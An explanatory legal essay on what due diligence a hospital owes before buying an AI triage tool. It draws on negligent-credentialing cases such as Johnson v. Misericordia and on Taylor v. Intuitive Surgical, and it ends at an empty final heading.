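# What due diligence a deployer owes before procuring an AI system

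## Buyers, vendors and the legal duty of care

Due diligence means the checks a reasonable buyer makes before relying on a person or product. Many of the organisations that use AI on patients, customers, job applicants or citizens did not build it and cannot easily see how it works. When such a system injures someone, a court may have to decide how much the buyer should have found out before buying it.

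A hospital might buy software to rank its emergency patients by urgency, which triage nurses already do on a scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that three US emergency departments added to the nurses' screens. It uses the patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint, known medical problems and way of arriving to estimate the risk of death or intensive care, emergency surgery, and admission. The nurse sees a recommended level and a short explanation within seconds, and may overrule the recommendation.

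Buyers have clear reasons to want the tool. After it arrived, the share of patients at levels 4 and 5 rose from 23.9% to 35.4%, the median stay fell from 311 minutes to 292, and the departments handled 9.6% more visits. Revenue was $15.4 million higher over the 180-day periods that Levin and colleagues compared. They estimate that operating margin rose by between $0.9 million and $12.6 million, depending on how one counts a hospital's fixed costs. Two of the eight authors work at the company Danaher Diagnostics. But patients at levels 4 and 5 commonly go to a fast-track area, sometimes one without beds. If the software sends a patient with an early heart attack there, that patient misses the immediate examination that a level 2 rating would have brought.

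### Deployer, vendor and developer

Up to three organisations are involved in that one recommendation. The hospital is the deployer because it uses the system in its own work. The vendor sells the system to the hospital. The developer built the underlying model and may also be the vendor. The algorithms that Levin and colleagues describe were specific to each site. A triage assistant that runs on a general-purpose language model would usually have a separate developer, and a change to that model could alter the assistant's advice even if the vendor changed none of its own code.

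Knowledge of an AI system and control over it are divided among the hospital, the vendor and the developer. The hospital knows its patients, which local rules its nurses follow and whether they read the system's explanations. *Artificial intelligence to improve patient care in emergency medicine* reports questionable accuracy from one AI triage tool, because triage rules differ between countries and regions and every system needs adjusting to them. The hospital also controls whether to buy the software, how to train staff and when to switch it off. The vendor knows how the product scored in testing and what other customers have complained about, and it controls the design, the updates and the first draft of the contract. The developer knows what data went into the model and may not have designed it for emergency patients.

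Alaap Shah, a lawyer who advises hospitals, points out in Epstein Becker Green's *Alaap B. Shah Featured in PYMNTS on Building Defensible AI Governance* that developers often hold the logs and performance data a hospital would need to explain a failure. According to the law firm commentary A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, liability for negligence in England is more likely to fall on deployers and on the companies that build applications, unless a contract shifts it. Those companies may try to disclaim liability to their customers but fail to get matching protection from the developers that supply their models.

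### What a patient must prove

Negligence law makes people pay for harm they cause through carelessness. A claim has four parts and fails if any one is missing. Suppose the software gives level 4 to a woman with an unusual heart attack, the nurse accepts it, and the woman's heart suffers lasting damage before a doctor examines her.

A patient who sues must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, meaning that the law required it to take care towards her. A hospital's duty to its patient is rarely in doubt, but it is less settled whether the companies further up the supply chain owe her one too.

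She must show that the hospital breached its duty by falling below the standard of care, which is what a reasonable hospital in its position would have done. A wrong recommendation does not by itself prove a breach, because nurses working alone also miss heart attacks and a reasonable hospital may use an imperfect tool. The test is whether a reasonable hospital would have bought this software on this evidence and used it in this way.

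The woman must also prove causation, which is probably the hardest part when the complaint is about purchasing. She must show that proper checks would have uncovered the weakness, that the hospital would then have rejected or changed the tool, and that she would then have received treatment in time to make a difference. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), a law firm's commentary for hospitals and their insurers, warns that this may be difficult if nobody can reproduce what the AI would have generated had it been used appropriately.

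Last, there must be damage. A hospital that buys carelessly and is lucky owes nothing in negligence.

### Another's fault and one's own

A hospital can be liable in two ways, and only one of them depends on how it bought the software. If a nurse ignored obvious signs of a heart attack because the screen showed a 4, the nurse was careless, and the hospital pays as the nurse's employer even if its managers did everything right. This is vicarious liability, which means liability for another's fault because of the relationship between them. Direct liability is for the organisation's own fault, such as choosing a tool without checking it.

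Under English law, no one is vicariously liable for the acts of an AI system itself. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues, July 2026), a statement for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, sets out how existing English law would treat harm from AI. As Mandagere (2026) summarises the point in *You could be liable for not using AI*, a person can be vicariously liable only for the wrongs of another person, and an AI system has no legal personhood. An employer can still be liable for an employee who misuses the system.

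If the nurse acted reasonably in trusting the software, there is no human fault at the bedside for the hospital to answer for. Clyde & Co expect defendants to argue this, and patients then to turn to the companies that developed or supplied the tool. In the United States, AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026) describes vendors' exposure as limited and says that negligence liability generally falls on physicians, with hospitals sharing it in some cases. A patient whose doctor and nurse both acted reasonably may therefore have only one promising complaint against the hospital, that it should never have given them the software to use.

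English law narrows the gap with the non-delegable duty, which an organisation cannot discharge by handing the work to someone else. In the example that Mandagere takes from the statement, a National Health Service trust buys a diagnostic tool and uses it in patient care. The trust cannot escape liability by blaming a defect on the company that built the application, because diagnosis is part of the care it undertook to provide, though it may try to recover the money afterwards. Careful buying still matters, but more as a way to avoid harm than as a defence.

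### Section 411

In American law, someone who hires an independent contractor is generally not liable for the contractor's negligence. A contractor, unlike an employee, runs its own business and controls how it does the work. But the hirer must choose the contractor with care. The usual statement of this duty is section 411 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts. The Restatements are summaries of American judge-made law written by the American Law Institute, a group of judges, professors and practising lawyers. They do not bind a court unless it adopts them.

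Section 411 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, published in 1965, makes the hirer liable for physical harm to third persons if it fails to take reasonable care "to employ a competent and careful contractor". The rule covers work that carries a risk of physical harm unless it is done skilfully and carefully, and the performance of any duty the hirer owes to third persons. Emergency triage seems to fall into both categories.

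In practice, the injured person has to establish, among other things, that the hirer took too little care in choosing the contractor. The Minnesota Supreme Court explained in *Alonzo v. Menholt* (2024) that the care required increases with the danger of the work and the skill it demands. A hirer may assume that a contractor of good reputation is competent to do simple, low-risk jobs, but may have to go to "considerable pains to investigate the reputation of the contractor" when the work is highly dangerous and needs special skill.

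The other is that the careless choice caused the harm, and the harm must come from the quality that made the contractor a bad choice. If a contractor lacked skill but had always been attentive, the hirer is liable for accidents caused by the lack of skill, but not for one caused by a moment's inattention. By analogy, a hospital that never asked how its triage software performs on elderly patients would be liable for errors caused by the software's weakness with those patients, but not for an injury during an unrelated network failure.

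*Alonzo* also bears on how far up the supply chain a buyer must look. A farm hired a neighbouring farm to haul sugar beets and asked nothing about its drivers. One of them had a suspended licence and caused a serious crash. The trial judge thought the neighbour's hiring of drivers was "one step too far removed" from the first farm's choice, but an appeal judge thought a jury could reasonably disagree. The state's highest court recognised the claim in principle but split evenly on whether the first farm should face trial, so that farm's win stood. A hospital that questions its vendor but never asks whose model the vendor uses is in much the same position, and *Alonzo* does not settle what it owes.

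Most American states recognise this kind of claim, and it is in active use. Husch Blackwell's *Supreme Court Clears Path for Negligent-Hiring Claims Against Transportation Brokers* (2026) reports that the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously in May 2026 that federal transport law does not block such claims against the brokers who choose trucking companies. But section 411 covers only physical harm. A job applicant whom a screening program wrongly rejects, or a shopper whom a camera system wrongly flags, would have to sue under some other law.

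### Why software fits awkwardly

Section 411 is about someone a hospital hires, so a court would have to stretch it to cover triage software, which a hospital buys. The court could instead treat the software like a scanner or a surgical robot and ask what care a hospital owes over its equipment.

Each approach has a developed body of law behind it. For people, hospitals have a duty to check the doctors they admit to practise, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court recognised in *Johnson v. Misericordia*; *Alonzo* treats that kind of claim as closely related to section 411. For things, cases such as *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* address the warnings that a manufacturer owes to a hospital buying its surgical robot. Section 307 of the first Restatement of Torts covered both people and things. *Harvey v. Corr*, a road-accident case, quotes the section, under which it is negligent to use "an instrumentality,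 whether a human being or thing" that one knows or should know to be unfit, where this puts others at unreasonable risk.

Under existing doctrine, a court would probably treat an AI system as equipment. Dalton Powell, writing on AI and legal personhood, notes that the Restatement (Third) of Agency regards computer programs as mere instrumentalities of the person who uses them. Courts have handled some software this way. Stanford HAI's *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (2024), a policy brief by Neel Guha and Michelle Mello, mentions a negligence suit against a hospital that had allegedly failed to update the software on a surgical microscope.

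Yet a triage tool resembles a doctor in ways that a microscope does not. It assesses each patient, and it can be good with some groups and poor with others. Nobody can tell which by looking at it, so a buyer learns more from its track record than from an inspection. The comparison with doctors fails in other respects. Software has no licence to lose, it cannot explain in an interview what went wrong at its last hospital, and the vendor may replace it overnight with a version that behaves differently. The vendor, however, is a business with a reputation. Where it hosts the system, tunes it to the site and maintains it, a patient's lawyer could argue that the hospital has in substance hired a contractor, and that section 411 applies directly to the choice of vendor.

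Product liability, the law that makes manufacturers answer for defective goods, developed around tangible objects. Guha and Mello reviewed 51 court decisions on physical injuries from AI and other software, and found that courts hesitate to apply it to something intangible. Most states also require the patient to show that a safer design was available, which is hard to do when the model is opaque. Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* finds the reluctance strongest where stand-alone software only informs or advises, which is how a vendor would describe a triage recommendation. Plaintiffs are pressing for change, but while manufacturers remain hard to hold liable, the buyer's conduct matters more.

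### What a careful buyer would have to do

Whichever analogy a court prefers, it will want to know what the hospital checked before buying. Mandagere reports that an English court would often need to examine how the AI was tested, whether the defendant took reasonable steps to select a model, and whether using AI was reasonable at all. Under section 411, a hirer should investigate reputation, but reputation is weak evidence for an AI system because good results at one hospital may not carry over to another. Local validation, which measures the system's accuracy on the hospital's own patients, is a stronger check. Refusing to buy can also carry legal risk, because under the English statement a professional could be negligent for failing to use an effective tool.

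A buyer must also decide what access to demand, since that limits what it can check. Audit access may cover only documents and outputs, or extend to logs, training data and the model itself. Access also matters after an injury, because English courts may read the patient's evidence generously and the defendant's critically if the defendant failed to keep a record it should have kept. Clyde & Co put much weight on indemnity clauses, in which the vendor agrees to cover the hospital's losses from claims, but these clauses give the hospital no information before someone is hurt.

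A deployer also has to keep checking the system after signing the contract. Its performance may shift when patients or clinical practice change, or when the vendor issues an update, a problem known as drift. The law has long dealt with similar wear in equipment. In *Harvey v. Corr*, the judges thought that ordinary prudence required anyone operating a thirteen-year-old motor vehicle on a public highway to have it inspected for mechanical defects at reasonable intervals. It is much less obvious what interval is reasonable for software that may change every month, or what the inspector should measure.

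People disagree about whether the threat of liability would make buyers do these things better. The farm that was sued in *Alonzo* argued that a duty to vet contractors would bring cost and delay, and the US Chamber of Commerce warned of higher risks and costs for businesses. The court replied that organisations which regularly use contractors often have vetting procedures already, so the added burden would be small. That reasoning applies less well to AI, because a hospital may have no established procedure for vetting it and may lack the access needed to carry one out. Guha and Mello add that excessive fear of liability can make organisations too cautious about adopting useful tools. A duty to check improves safety only if checks can find the faults that hurt people and the buyer can then get those faults fixed or decline to buy.

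## Johnson v. Misericordia: the hospital's duty to check its doctors

Many doctors who operate in American hospitals run their own practices and are not hospital employees. The hospital grants them privileges, which means permission to treat patients there and perform particular procedures. Hospitals used to argue that they only supplied the building and the nurses, so a patient injured by such a doctor had a claim only against the doctor. The Illinois Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), one of the leading cases to do so.

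Dorrence Darling, aged 18, broke his leg in a college football game in November 1960, and the doctor on emergency call set it in plaster. Darling was soon in great pain, and his toes became swollen and dark, then cold and numb. Over the next three days the doctor notched the cast, cut it and finally sawed it open, cutting the leg on both sides. One witness described the smell as the worst they had encountered since the Second World War. The hospital did not review the doctor's work or require him to consult a specialist. After two weeks, Darling moved to a hospital in St Louis, where surgeons tried to save the leg but eventually amputated it below the knee.

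The doctor settled for $40,000, which left the hospital to pay $110,000 of a $150,000 verdict. The judges thought the verdict could be supported either by the hospital's having too few nurses able to recognise gangrene and raise the alarm, or by its failure to review the treatment and call in consultants. Neither failure concerned how the hospital chose the doctor. The hospital's own brief accepted that it owed reasonable care in selecting doctors, but argued that nobody could expect more of it.

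The hospital also argued that it had done what similar hospitals did. The Illinois Supreme Court answered that custom helps to show which precautions are feasible but is never conclusive, because a whole trade may be slow to adopt a new precaution. It treated accreditation standards, state licensing rules and the hospital's bylaws the same way, as evidence for the jury rather than a full definition of the duty. On that reasoning, a hospital could not defend buying an untested AI tool merely by showing that other hospitals had also bought it untested.

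### What Dr Salinsky wrote

In *Johnson v. Misericordia Community Hosp* (1981), the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that a hospital can itself be at fault for its choice of doctor. In July 1975 Dr Lester Salinsky operated on James Johnson, aged 17, at Misericordia Community Hospital in Milwaukee to remove a fragment of a metal pin that Salinsky had put into Johnson's right hip in 1969. The fragment was in the back of the bone, but Salinsky went in from the front and damaged the main nerve and artery of the thigh.

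The Wisconsin Court of Appeals described the results of the operation in the hospital's first appeal, *Johnson v. Misericordia Community Hospital* (1980). Johnson had been playing basketball before the operation. By the time of the trial, he could not walk more than two blocks at a time, and cigarette ash had burned his thigh without his feeling it.

Salinsky had applied to join Misericordia's staff in March 1973. He wrote that he held orthopaedic privileges at one Milwaukee hospital and was a consultant at two others. He said that no hospital had ever suspended, reduced, revoked or declined to renew his privileges. He declared that he was requesting privileges only for procedures in which he was certified. He left every question about his malpractice insurance blank.

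By signing the form, Salinsky also authorised Misericordia to question his insurers and every hospital he had worked with, and he released from liability anyone who answered in good faith. Misericordia did not use this permission. Its staff coordinator, whose job included contacting references, contacted none because she believed that Salinsky had joined the staff before she did. The hospital had no working credentials committee, the group of doctors that normally investigates applicants. Its executive committee was supposed to do the work instead, but the only member who testified could not recall a meeting that considered the application. Salinsky himself signed the approval of his appointment, and he soon became chief of staff.

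### What the references would have said

The hospital where Salinsky actually had privileges could have told Misericordia the most. In December 1972 its executive committee received a report of "continued flagrant bad practices" and suspended him from hip surgery. Three orthopaedic surgeons reviewed his cases. On their recommendation, in January 1973, two months before he applied to Misericordia, the hospital withdrew his hip privileges and ordered him to consult a colleague before any open operation.

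The two hospitals where the doctor claimed to be a consultant had no record of him. Mount Sinai Hospital had allowed him only simple procedures since 1947 and had refused his request for more. He had no certificate in orthopaedics and was not eligible for one. By the time he was appointed, the county court's files held seven malpractice suits against him.

Another Milwaukee hospital had already made the check that Misericordia skipped. When Salinsky applied to St Anthony's in 1970, its administrator contacted the hospital where Salinsky had privileges. The administrator there advised caution, and St Anthony's turned him down in January 1971.

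The trial judge thought the lawsuits mattered whether or not the patients had won, because so many suits were a "red flag" that called for questions. The Wisconsin Supreme Court could infer only that Salinsky had left blanks on the form because he had something to hide. A buyer could infer the same about a vendor that is silent about known failures.

### Fault and damages

Salinsky settled before trial for $140,000. The jury still had to decide whether he had been negligent, because the hospital's carelessness in choosing him could have hurt Johnson only through a negligent operation. It found Salinsky negligent and assigned 20% of the fault to him and 80% to the hospital. It valued Johnson's injuries at $315,000 and his lost earning capacity at $90,000. After subtracting Salinsky's 20% and adding costs and interest, the trial court entered judgment against the hospital for $333,429.

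The Court of Appeals upheld the 80/20 split because some credible evidence supported it, which is a low standard. One jury's figure is also a poor guide to how another would divide fault between a hospital and a software company. Still, these jurors assigned four times as much fault to the hospital that had chosen the surgeon as to the surgeon.

### Why ignorance was no defence

The Wisconsin Supreme Court required Johnson to show only that the hospital had not made a reasonable effort to find out whether Salinsky was qualified. Misericordia had argued that Johnson must prove that Salinsky was already incompetent before the operation and that the hospital knew or should have known it. The standard was the care that the average hospital takes in choosing its medical staff, which witnesses who knew the usual procedures had to explain.

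Wisconsin changed the measure in 1998, when its model jury instructions began referring to a reasonable hospital instead of an average one (Wisconsin Court System, *Wis JI-Civil Filing Instructions*, 2024). The change could matter a good deal for a new technology. If most hospitals buy AI tools after little testing, a hospital that does the same is average, but a jury might not find it reasonable.

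Nobody showed that anyone at Misericordia knew about Salinsky's record. The court nevertheless charged the hospital with constructive knowledge, meaning whatever it would have learned by taking ordinary care. A person who has reason to ask and the means of finding out, but does not ask, counts in law as knowing the answer. The Court of Appeals had explained in *Johnson v. Misericordia Community Hospital* that if only actual knowledge counted, a simple denial would be a good defence, and a hospital would be safer from lawsuits the less it knew about its doctors.

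Constructive knowledge covers only what a reasonable inquiry would have turned up. If a hospital asks a vendor for error rates by age group and the vendor refuses, a court could not fairly treat the hospital as having known the rates. But the hospital knows that the vendor refused, and the court could ask whether a reasonable hospital would have bought the product anyway.

The Wisconsin judges followed a 1972 Georgia case, *Mitchell County Hospital Authority v. Joiner*, in which a hospital had accepted a doctor because he held a state licence and its own staff recommended him. The Georgia courts held that this did not satisfy the hospital's duty to look into his competence. By analogy, a regulator's clearance of an AI product would be useful evidence for a buyer but would not replace the buyer's own check. A hospital's board also remains responsible if it delegates the investigation to a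 committee. But a hospital does not guarantee that its doctors are competent, and one that checks properly is not negligent if a doctor later makes a mistake.

### From a careless check to an injury

In *Johnson*, connecting the careless check to the injury took three steps.

1. The doctor was negligent. In Johnson's case, undisputed expert evidence showed that the operation did not follow good orthopaedic practice. Had Salinsky operated competently and the surgery simply failed, Johnson would have had no claim, however careless the hospital had been.

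2. A proper check would have found the problem. Calls to the hospitals connected with Salinsky's application would have revealed the lost hip privileges, the rejection by St Anthony's and the invented consultancies.

3. A reasonable hospital that knew these facts would have refused him. A hospital administrator and a professor of orthopaedic surgery, both familiar with credentials committees, testified that it would.

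In *Ferguson v. Gonyaw*, a 1975 Michigan case that both Wisconsin courts discuss, the claim failed at the second step. The hospital had no letters or notes of telephone calls to show that anyone had checked a neurosurgeon's references, and the judges agreed that it had not acted as a reasonable hospital would. The hospital still won because a proper check would have found the surgeon qualified.

Misericordia also argued that it had not caused the harm, because Salinsky would have done the same operation at West Side Hospital if Misericordia had turned him away. The Court of Appeals rejected this argument because Misericordia had not proved that Salinsky was on West Side's staff, and he admitted that West Side restricted his hip replacements. The judges added that any defendant could escape liability if it only had to say that the harm would have happened anyway. A hospital that buys popular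 software might make this argument more convincingly, because a nearby hospital may well use the same product. It would presumably still have to prove that the patient would have gone there and suffered the same harm.

The third step is probably harder to prove for software. No sensible hospital would have let Salinsky operate on hips. But suppose triage software underrates heart attacks in women while doing better than nurses with everyone else. A reasonable hospital might refuse it, or might buy it and tell nurses to ignore its ratings for women with chest pain. If the hospital would have bought it, an injured patient would have to show that this instruction would have protected her. The second step is also difficult, because a small hospital may see too few women with heart attacks for a test on its own records to expose the weakness.

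### How hospitals check doctors now

ECRI's *Medical Staff Credentialing and Privileging* (2020), guidance from a patient-safety organisation, describes the process by which doctors present their credentials and ask for specific clinical privileges. Wisconsin's jury directions set out what reasonable care in an investigation requires. The hospital must:

- obtain a completed application;
- verify what the applicant says, especially about education, training and experience;
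- ask the applicant's peers, including people the applicant did not name;
- check the licence and any past or present challenge to it;
- ask about malpractice cases and about privileges or memberships that the applicant has lost.

In practice, a hospital verifies credentials with their original source. It asks the medical school whether it awarded the degree and the licensing board whether the licence is valid, rather than relying on the applicant's copies. This kind of check would have exposed the consultancies Salinsky falsely claimed.

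In 1980 the Court of Appeals suggested that legislators or regulators should require a system for sharing information about doctors' loss of hospital privileges. Congress later set one up, the National Practitioner Data Bank (NPDB), which collects reports of malpractice payments, action against licences and loss of hospital privileges. According to the NPDB's guidance, *Hospitals*, hospitals are the only health care organisations that federal law requires to search it. They must search when a practitioner applies and every two years afterwards. Under the statute, *Duty of Hospitals To Obtain Information*, a hospital that did not search is presumed in a malpractice case to know whatever the Data Bank held about the doctor, which turns the reasoning of *Johnson* into a fixed rule.

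An empty Data Bank search doesn't prove that a doctor's record is clean, because some hospitals fail to report. *Hospitals Underreport to NPDB, Creating Doubt* quotes Lindstrom, who describes the Data Bank as a flagging system that was never meant to be a hospital's only source. Administrators who stop checking after an empty search have misunderstood the Data Bank's purpose.

Passing these checks does not entitle a doctor to perform every procedure. A policy at Stanford Children's Health and two related hospitals requires each hospital to approve a practitioner's credentials and privileges separately, and privileges cover defined procedures. Limiting privileges this way matters because competence varies by task. Mount Sinai, for example, was willing to let Salinsky set simple fractures.

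Hospitals then review a new doctor's early work. The Credentialing Resource Center, a trade publisher, says the main hospital accreditors expect a focused evaluation of new privileges and continuing evaluation afterwards. Under Stanford Health Care's *Initial Focused Professional Practice Evaluation (IFPPE) for New Providers, New Privileges* (2025), the hospital may extend the first evaluation period if the doctor has treated too few patients to judge. The stated aim is to gather evidence of current competence specific to the organisation, so good references from elsewhere are not enough, even for an experienced surgeon.

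Continuing review of doctors also comes partly from case law. The Wisconsin judges relied on *Purcell v. Zimbelman*, a 1972 Arizona case in which a surgeon performed the wrong bowel operation on a patient after four others had already sued him and the hospital. The hospital was liable because it had done nothing about the surgeon. New Mexico's jury instruction, NMOneSource's *Duty of hospital; granting staff privileges*, requires reasonable diligence in obtaining information about a doctor's competence and in acting on it. At reappointment, the hospital decides again whether the doctor should stay.

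Full checks are slow and expensive, and in telemedicine one hospital may rely on another's. The American Academy of Neurology and two associations of neurosurgeons favour this arrangement in their *Teleneurocritical Care (TeleNCC) Consensus Statement* (2026), which covers specialists who advise distant intensive care units by video. The hospital that supplies the specialist vets them and should report any deficiency it later finds in its checks. The hospital that receives the advice keeps a contractual right to run its own full check.

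### Where patients lose

According to the Credentialing Resource Center, about 40 states recognise claims for negligent credentialing. Even in those states, a patient can lose for reasons unrelated to how well the hospital checked the doctor.

The Ohio Supreme Court case *Walling v. Brenya* (2022) concerned Raeann Walling, a young woman whose doctor treated her irregular heartbeat with three procedures, two of them at Toledo Hospital. The veins from her lungs narrowed, nobody discovered it in time, and she died in 2014. The doctor admitted in court that he had not looked at X-rays that might have led him to the problem. Four days into the trial, her father, acting for her estate, settled with the doctor on confidential terms.

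The judges held, five to two, that the settlement also ended the claim against the hospital. They accepted that negligent credentialing is a separate wrong from malpractice. But the claim could not proceed unless the doctor formally agreed that he had been negligent or a court found that he had, either earlier or in the same case. His admission under questioning was not enough, because it did not address causation and no jury had weighed it against his own evidence. The majority also worried that doctors would settle less often if patients could then involve them in a second dispute.

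Justice Brunner dissented, arguing that the reason for a doctor's absence should not matter. In *Schelling v. Humphrey* (2009), the same court had let the plaintiffs prove a bankrupt surgeon's malpractice as part of their claim against the hospital. Brunner thought the Wallings should have had the same chance. This view seems stronger, since the hospital can contest the doctor's negligence equally well in both situations.

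Ohio's rule would fit an AI system badly, because the system cannot be negligent in law or formally agree to anything. A court might require a finding against the nurse who followed the software's advice, but the nurse may have behaved reasonably. It might require a finding against the vendor, but then a confidential settlement with the vendor could also protect the hospital. Or it might follow the bankruptcy case and let the patient prove, in the suit against the hospital, that the software failed.

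The Texas Supreme Court held in *St. Luke's Episcopal Hospital v. Agbor* (1997) that hospitals are immune from liability for peer review unless they act with malice, so carelessness is not enough. Peer review is doctors' assessment of other doctors, including decisions about privileges. The legal commentary *Court overturns malicious credentialing verdict* describes a later case in which a hospital kept a doctor on after a neighbouring hospital had suspended him for operating on the wrong leg. A jury awarded $28.6 million in actual damages and $12 million in punitive damages, and attributed 40% to the hospital. The Texas Supreme Court overturned the finding of malicious credentialing, although it sympathised with the plaintiffs because the evidence they needed was confidential.

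In Johnson's case, the trial judge let the jury see other hospitals' committee records about Salinsky, to show what Misericordia could have found out. Where the law keeps such records secret, a patient may be unable to prove what a proper check would have revealed. Someone suing over software may face a similar obstacle, because the developer often holds the logs. In the Epstein Becker Green article, Alaap Shah describes the vendor contract as the mechanism hospitals need to control.

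Some states reject negligent credentialing claims, as Kentucky's Supreme Court did by a 6-0 vote in 2017. The American Medical Association's *State high court halts new way to bring liability lawsuits* reports critics' fear that such suits would leave patients with fewer places to go for care. Utah's highest court allowed a patient's claim in 2010, in *Archuleta v. St. Mark's Hospital*, but the legislature abolished such claims the next year in a one-sentence law (FindLaw, *Prohibition on cause of action for negligent credentialing*). Chiu (2025), writing for a malpractice insurer, reports a move the other way in West Virginia, where the highest court has allowed suits against health care employers for negligent supervision.

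### From doctors to software

Some researchers want to apply the whole system to AI. *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*, from Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, summarises a 2025 proposal by Eric Bressman, Carmel Shachar, Ariel Stern and Ateev Mehrotra. An AI system would pass tests of defined skills and serve a supervised "residency" at selected health systems before receiving a licence for particular functions. Each hospital's AI committee would decide which of those functions to allow locally, monitor the results and switch the system off if it fell below set thresholds. AI generally has no such licensing body, so a hospital has to do more of the checking itself.

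The table pairs each step in checking a doctor with what a hospital could do for an AI system.

| Checking a doctor | Counterpart for an AI system | Weak point of the counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Application, with consent to outside inquiries | Vendor's written answers on intended use, known failures and the underlying model, with a contractual right to verify them | The vendor may call the important details trade secrets |
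| Confirmation of training from the original source | Full test results from whoever ran the tests | The vendor may have run all of them |
| State licence and specialist certificate | Regulator's clearance, where the product needs it | Many products need none |
| Questions to former hospitals and unnamed peers | Questions to other customers, including those who stopped using the product | Customers may never have measured its accuracy |
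| Search of the National Practitioner Data Bank | Search of court files and public incident reports | No single database covers all products |
| Privileges for named procedures | Approval for named tasks and patient groups | Staff can easily put a general-purpose tool to other uses |
| Review of the first cases | Silent trial, in which the system runs on live cases without staff seeing its output, then limited use | Rare errors may not appear |
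| Continuing review | Regular comparison of output with what happened to patients | The hospital may not learn the outcome |
| Reappointment | A new decision to keep or drop the system, at fixed dates and after major updates | The vendor may not announce updates |

The biggest difference is the record a buyer can consult. Salinsky had worked in Milwaukee for more than 25 years, and several hospitals, a courthouse and most of the city's orthopaedic surgeons had information about him. A new AI product has no such record, and examination results do not make up for its absence. *Passing is not entrusting* (Nica, Istrate and Povoa, 2026) points out that a language model can pass a medical examination but cannot answer for the consequences of a clinical decision.

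A surgeon's skills change slowly, so last year's results are a fair guide to this year's. Even a good record is a weaker guide for an AI system, because after a software update it may describe a system that the hospital no longer uses. Reviewing the system every two years, as hospitals do when they reappoint doctors, would be far too infrequent.

Salinsky could injure only the patients he operated on, whereas an AI vendor may sell one product to thousands of sites and repeat the same error at all of them. With that many buyers, it is also wasteful for each hospital to repeat every check. A small hospital could instead rely on a large one's checks, as credentialing by proxy allows in telemedicine. That seems sensible for matters such as security or the vendor's honesty, but it works less well for accuracy, which depends on each hospital's own patients.

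Software is in one respect easier to check than a surgeon, because a hospital can run a triage tool on a thousand old cases whose outcomes it already knows. Under *Johnson*, a hospital is responsible for knowing what it could readily have found out. If such a test is cheap and the vendor permits it, a patient's lawyer could argue that the hospital should have known what the test would have shown.

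## Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical: what a seller must tell the hospital that buys a machine

A hospital can ask former employers about a surgeon, but often only the manufacturer knows when a machine is dangerous. In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc.* (2017), the Washington Supreme Court had to decide whether a manufacturer must warn the hospital that buys its machine or only the surgeon who uses it.

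Harrison Medical Center in Washington State had bought the da Vinci System, a surgical robot. The surgeon controls it remotely, and its instruments enter the body through small incisions, so patients recover faster than they do from open surgery. By the time of the decision, American surgeons used it for about 84% of prostate removals.

Intuitive Surgical, the manufacturer, gave surgeons a manual and a training course. It advised them not to use the robot to remove an obese patient's prostate, and its guideline was that patients should have a body mass index below 30. It also advised against operating on anyone who had had lower abdominal surgery, and warned that the patient must lie tilted steeply head-down. It recommended simple cases for a surgeon's first unsupervised operations.

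In September 2008 Dr Scott Bildsten used the robot to remove Fred Taylor's cancerous prostate. Taylor weighed 280 pounds, had a body mass index of 39 and had undergone three lower abdominal operations. Because of Taylor's weight, Bildsten did not tilt him steeply. Bildsten had removed 80 to 100 prostates by open surgery, but this was his first robotic operation without a supervisor, and he knew that Taylor "was not an optimal candidate".

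During the operation, Taylor's rectum tore. Bildsten switched to open surgery, and a second surgeon repaired the tear. Taylor's lungs failed, and so did his kidneys for a time. Afterwards he wore a colostomy bag and could not walk without help. He died about four years later, and a doctor testified that the complications had hastened his death.

### Two supervised operations

Harrison had let Bildsten operate alone after two supervised operations, the number in Intuitive's training programme. Tacoma General Hospital required three and Swedish Medical Center four. Experts testified that surgeons do not gain "confidence" with the robot until they have completed 150 to 250 procedures, so even Swedish required less than 3% of that experience. One more supervised case could still have mattered, because under Tacoma General's rule Bildsten would have had a supervisor when he operated on Taylor.

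No hospital could realistically supervise 150 operations for each surgeon. Harrison's list of its robotic operations, which Taylor's lawyers offered in evidence, had only 233 entries for the whole hospital. But a hospital can restrict which patients a surgeon operates on while the surgeon is still learning. Intuitive taught surgeons to begin with thin patients who had never had abdominal surgery, and Harrison could have made that a condition of Bildsten's privileges. The people who grant privileges need to know about the warnings to write such a rule.

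### Why warning the surgeon was not enough

Taylor sued Bildsten, Bildsten's partner, their practice and the hospital, and later added Intuitive. His wife, Josette, continued the case after he died. Every defendant except Intuitive settled before trial, and the jury considered only the claim that the company's warnings were inadequate. The trial judge declined to tell the jurors that Intuitive had a duty to warn the hospital. The jury found for Intuitive, concluding that it had not been negligent in warning Bildsten.

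The Washington Supreme Court set that verdict aside and ordered a new trial. Intuitive had relied on the learned intermediary doctrine, under which a manufacturer of medical products can meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor, who understands the product and knows the patient well enough to decide what the patient needs to hear. The majority replied that a surgeon has no comparable job of passing warnings on to the hospital, which decides who may use the robot. It noted that an aircraft manufacturer gives a manual to the airline as well as to the pilots.

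The judges also relied on the wording of Washington's product liability statute, which requires adequate warnings "with the product". They concluded that the hospital should receive the warnings too, since it buys and keeps the product. A separate provision of the statute requires warnings about dangers discovered after manufacture to go to "product users". A hospital buying software that changes after the sale would therefore be wise to require later warnings in its contract.

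The other main ground was the hospital's own duty to patients. Washington had recognised a duty like the one in *Johnson* in *Pedroza v. Bryant* (1984), under the name corporate negligence. Intuitive's lawyer had told the trial court that Harrison had an "independent, nondelegable duty to credential and to perform a due-diligence evaluation" of Bildsten. Such a duty would normally help a seller blame the buyer, but the judges used it against Intuitive because a hospital cannot set sensible conditions for using a robot without knowing the robot's risks.

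The judges also made the claim easier to prove by applying strict liability, under which the injured person need not show that the manufacturer was careless. Intuitive could still win the new trial. The judges allowed the next jury to consider whether Bildsten's negligence, after such specific warnings, was a superseding cause, meaning a later wrong that relieves the earlier wrongdoer of liability.

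### Would a warning to the hospital have helped?

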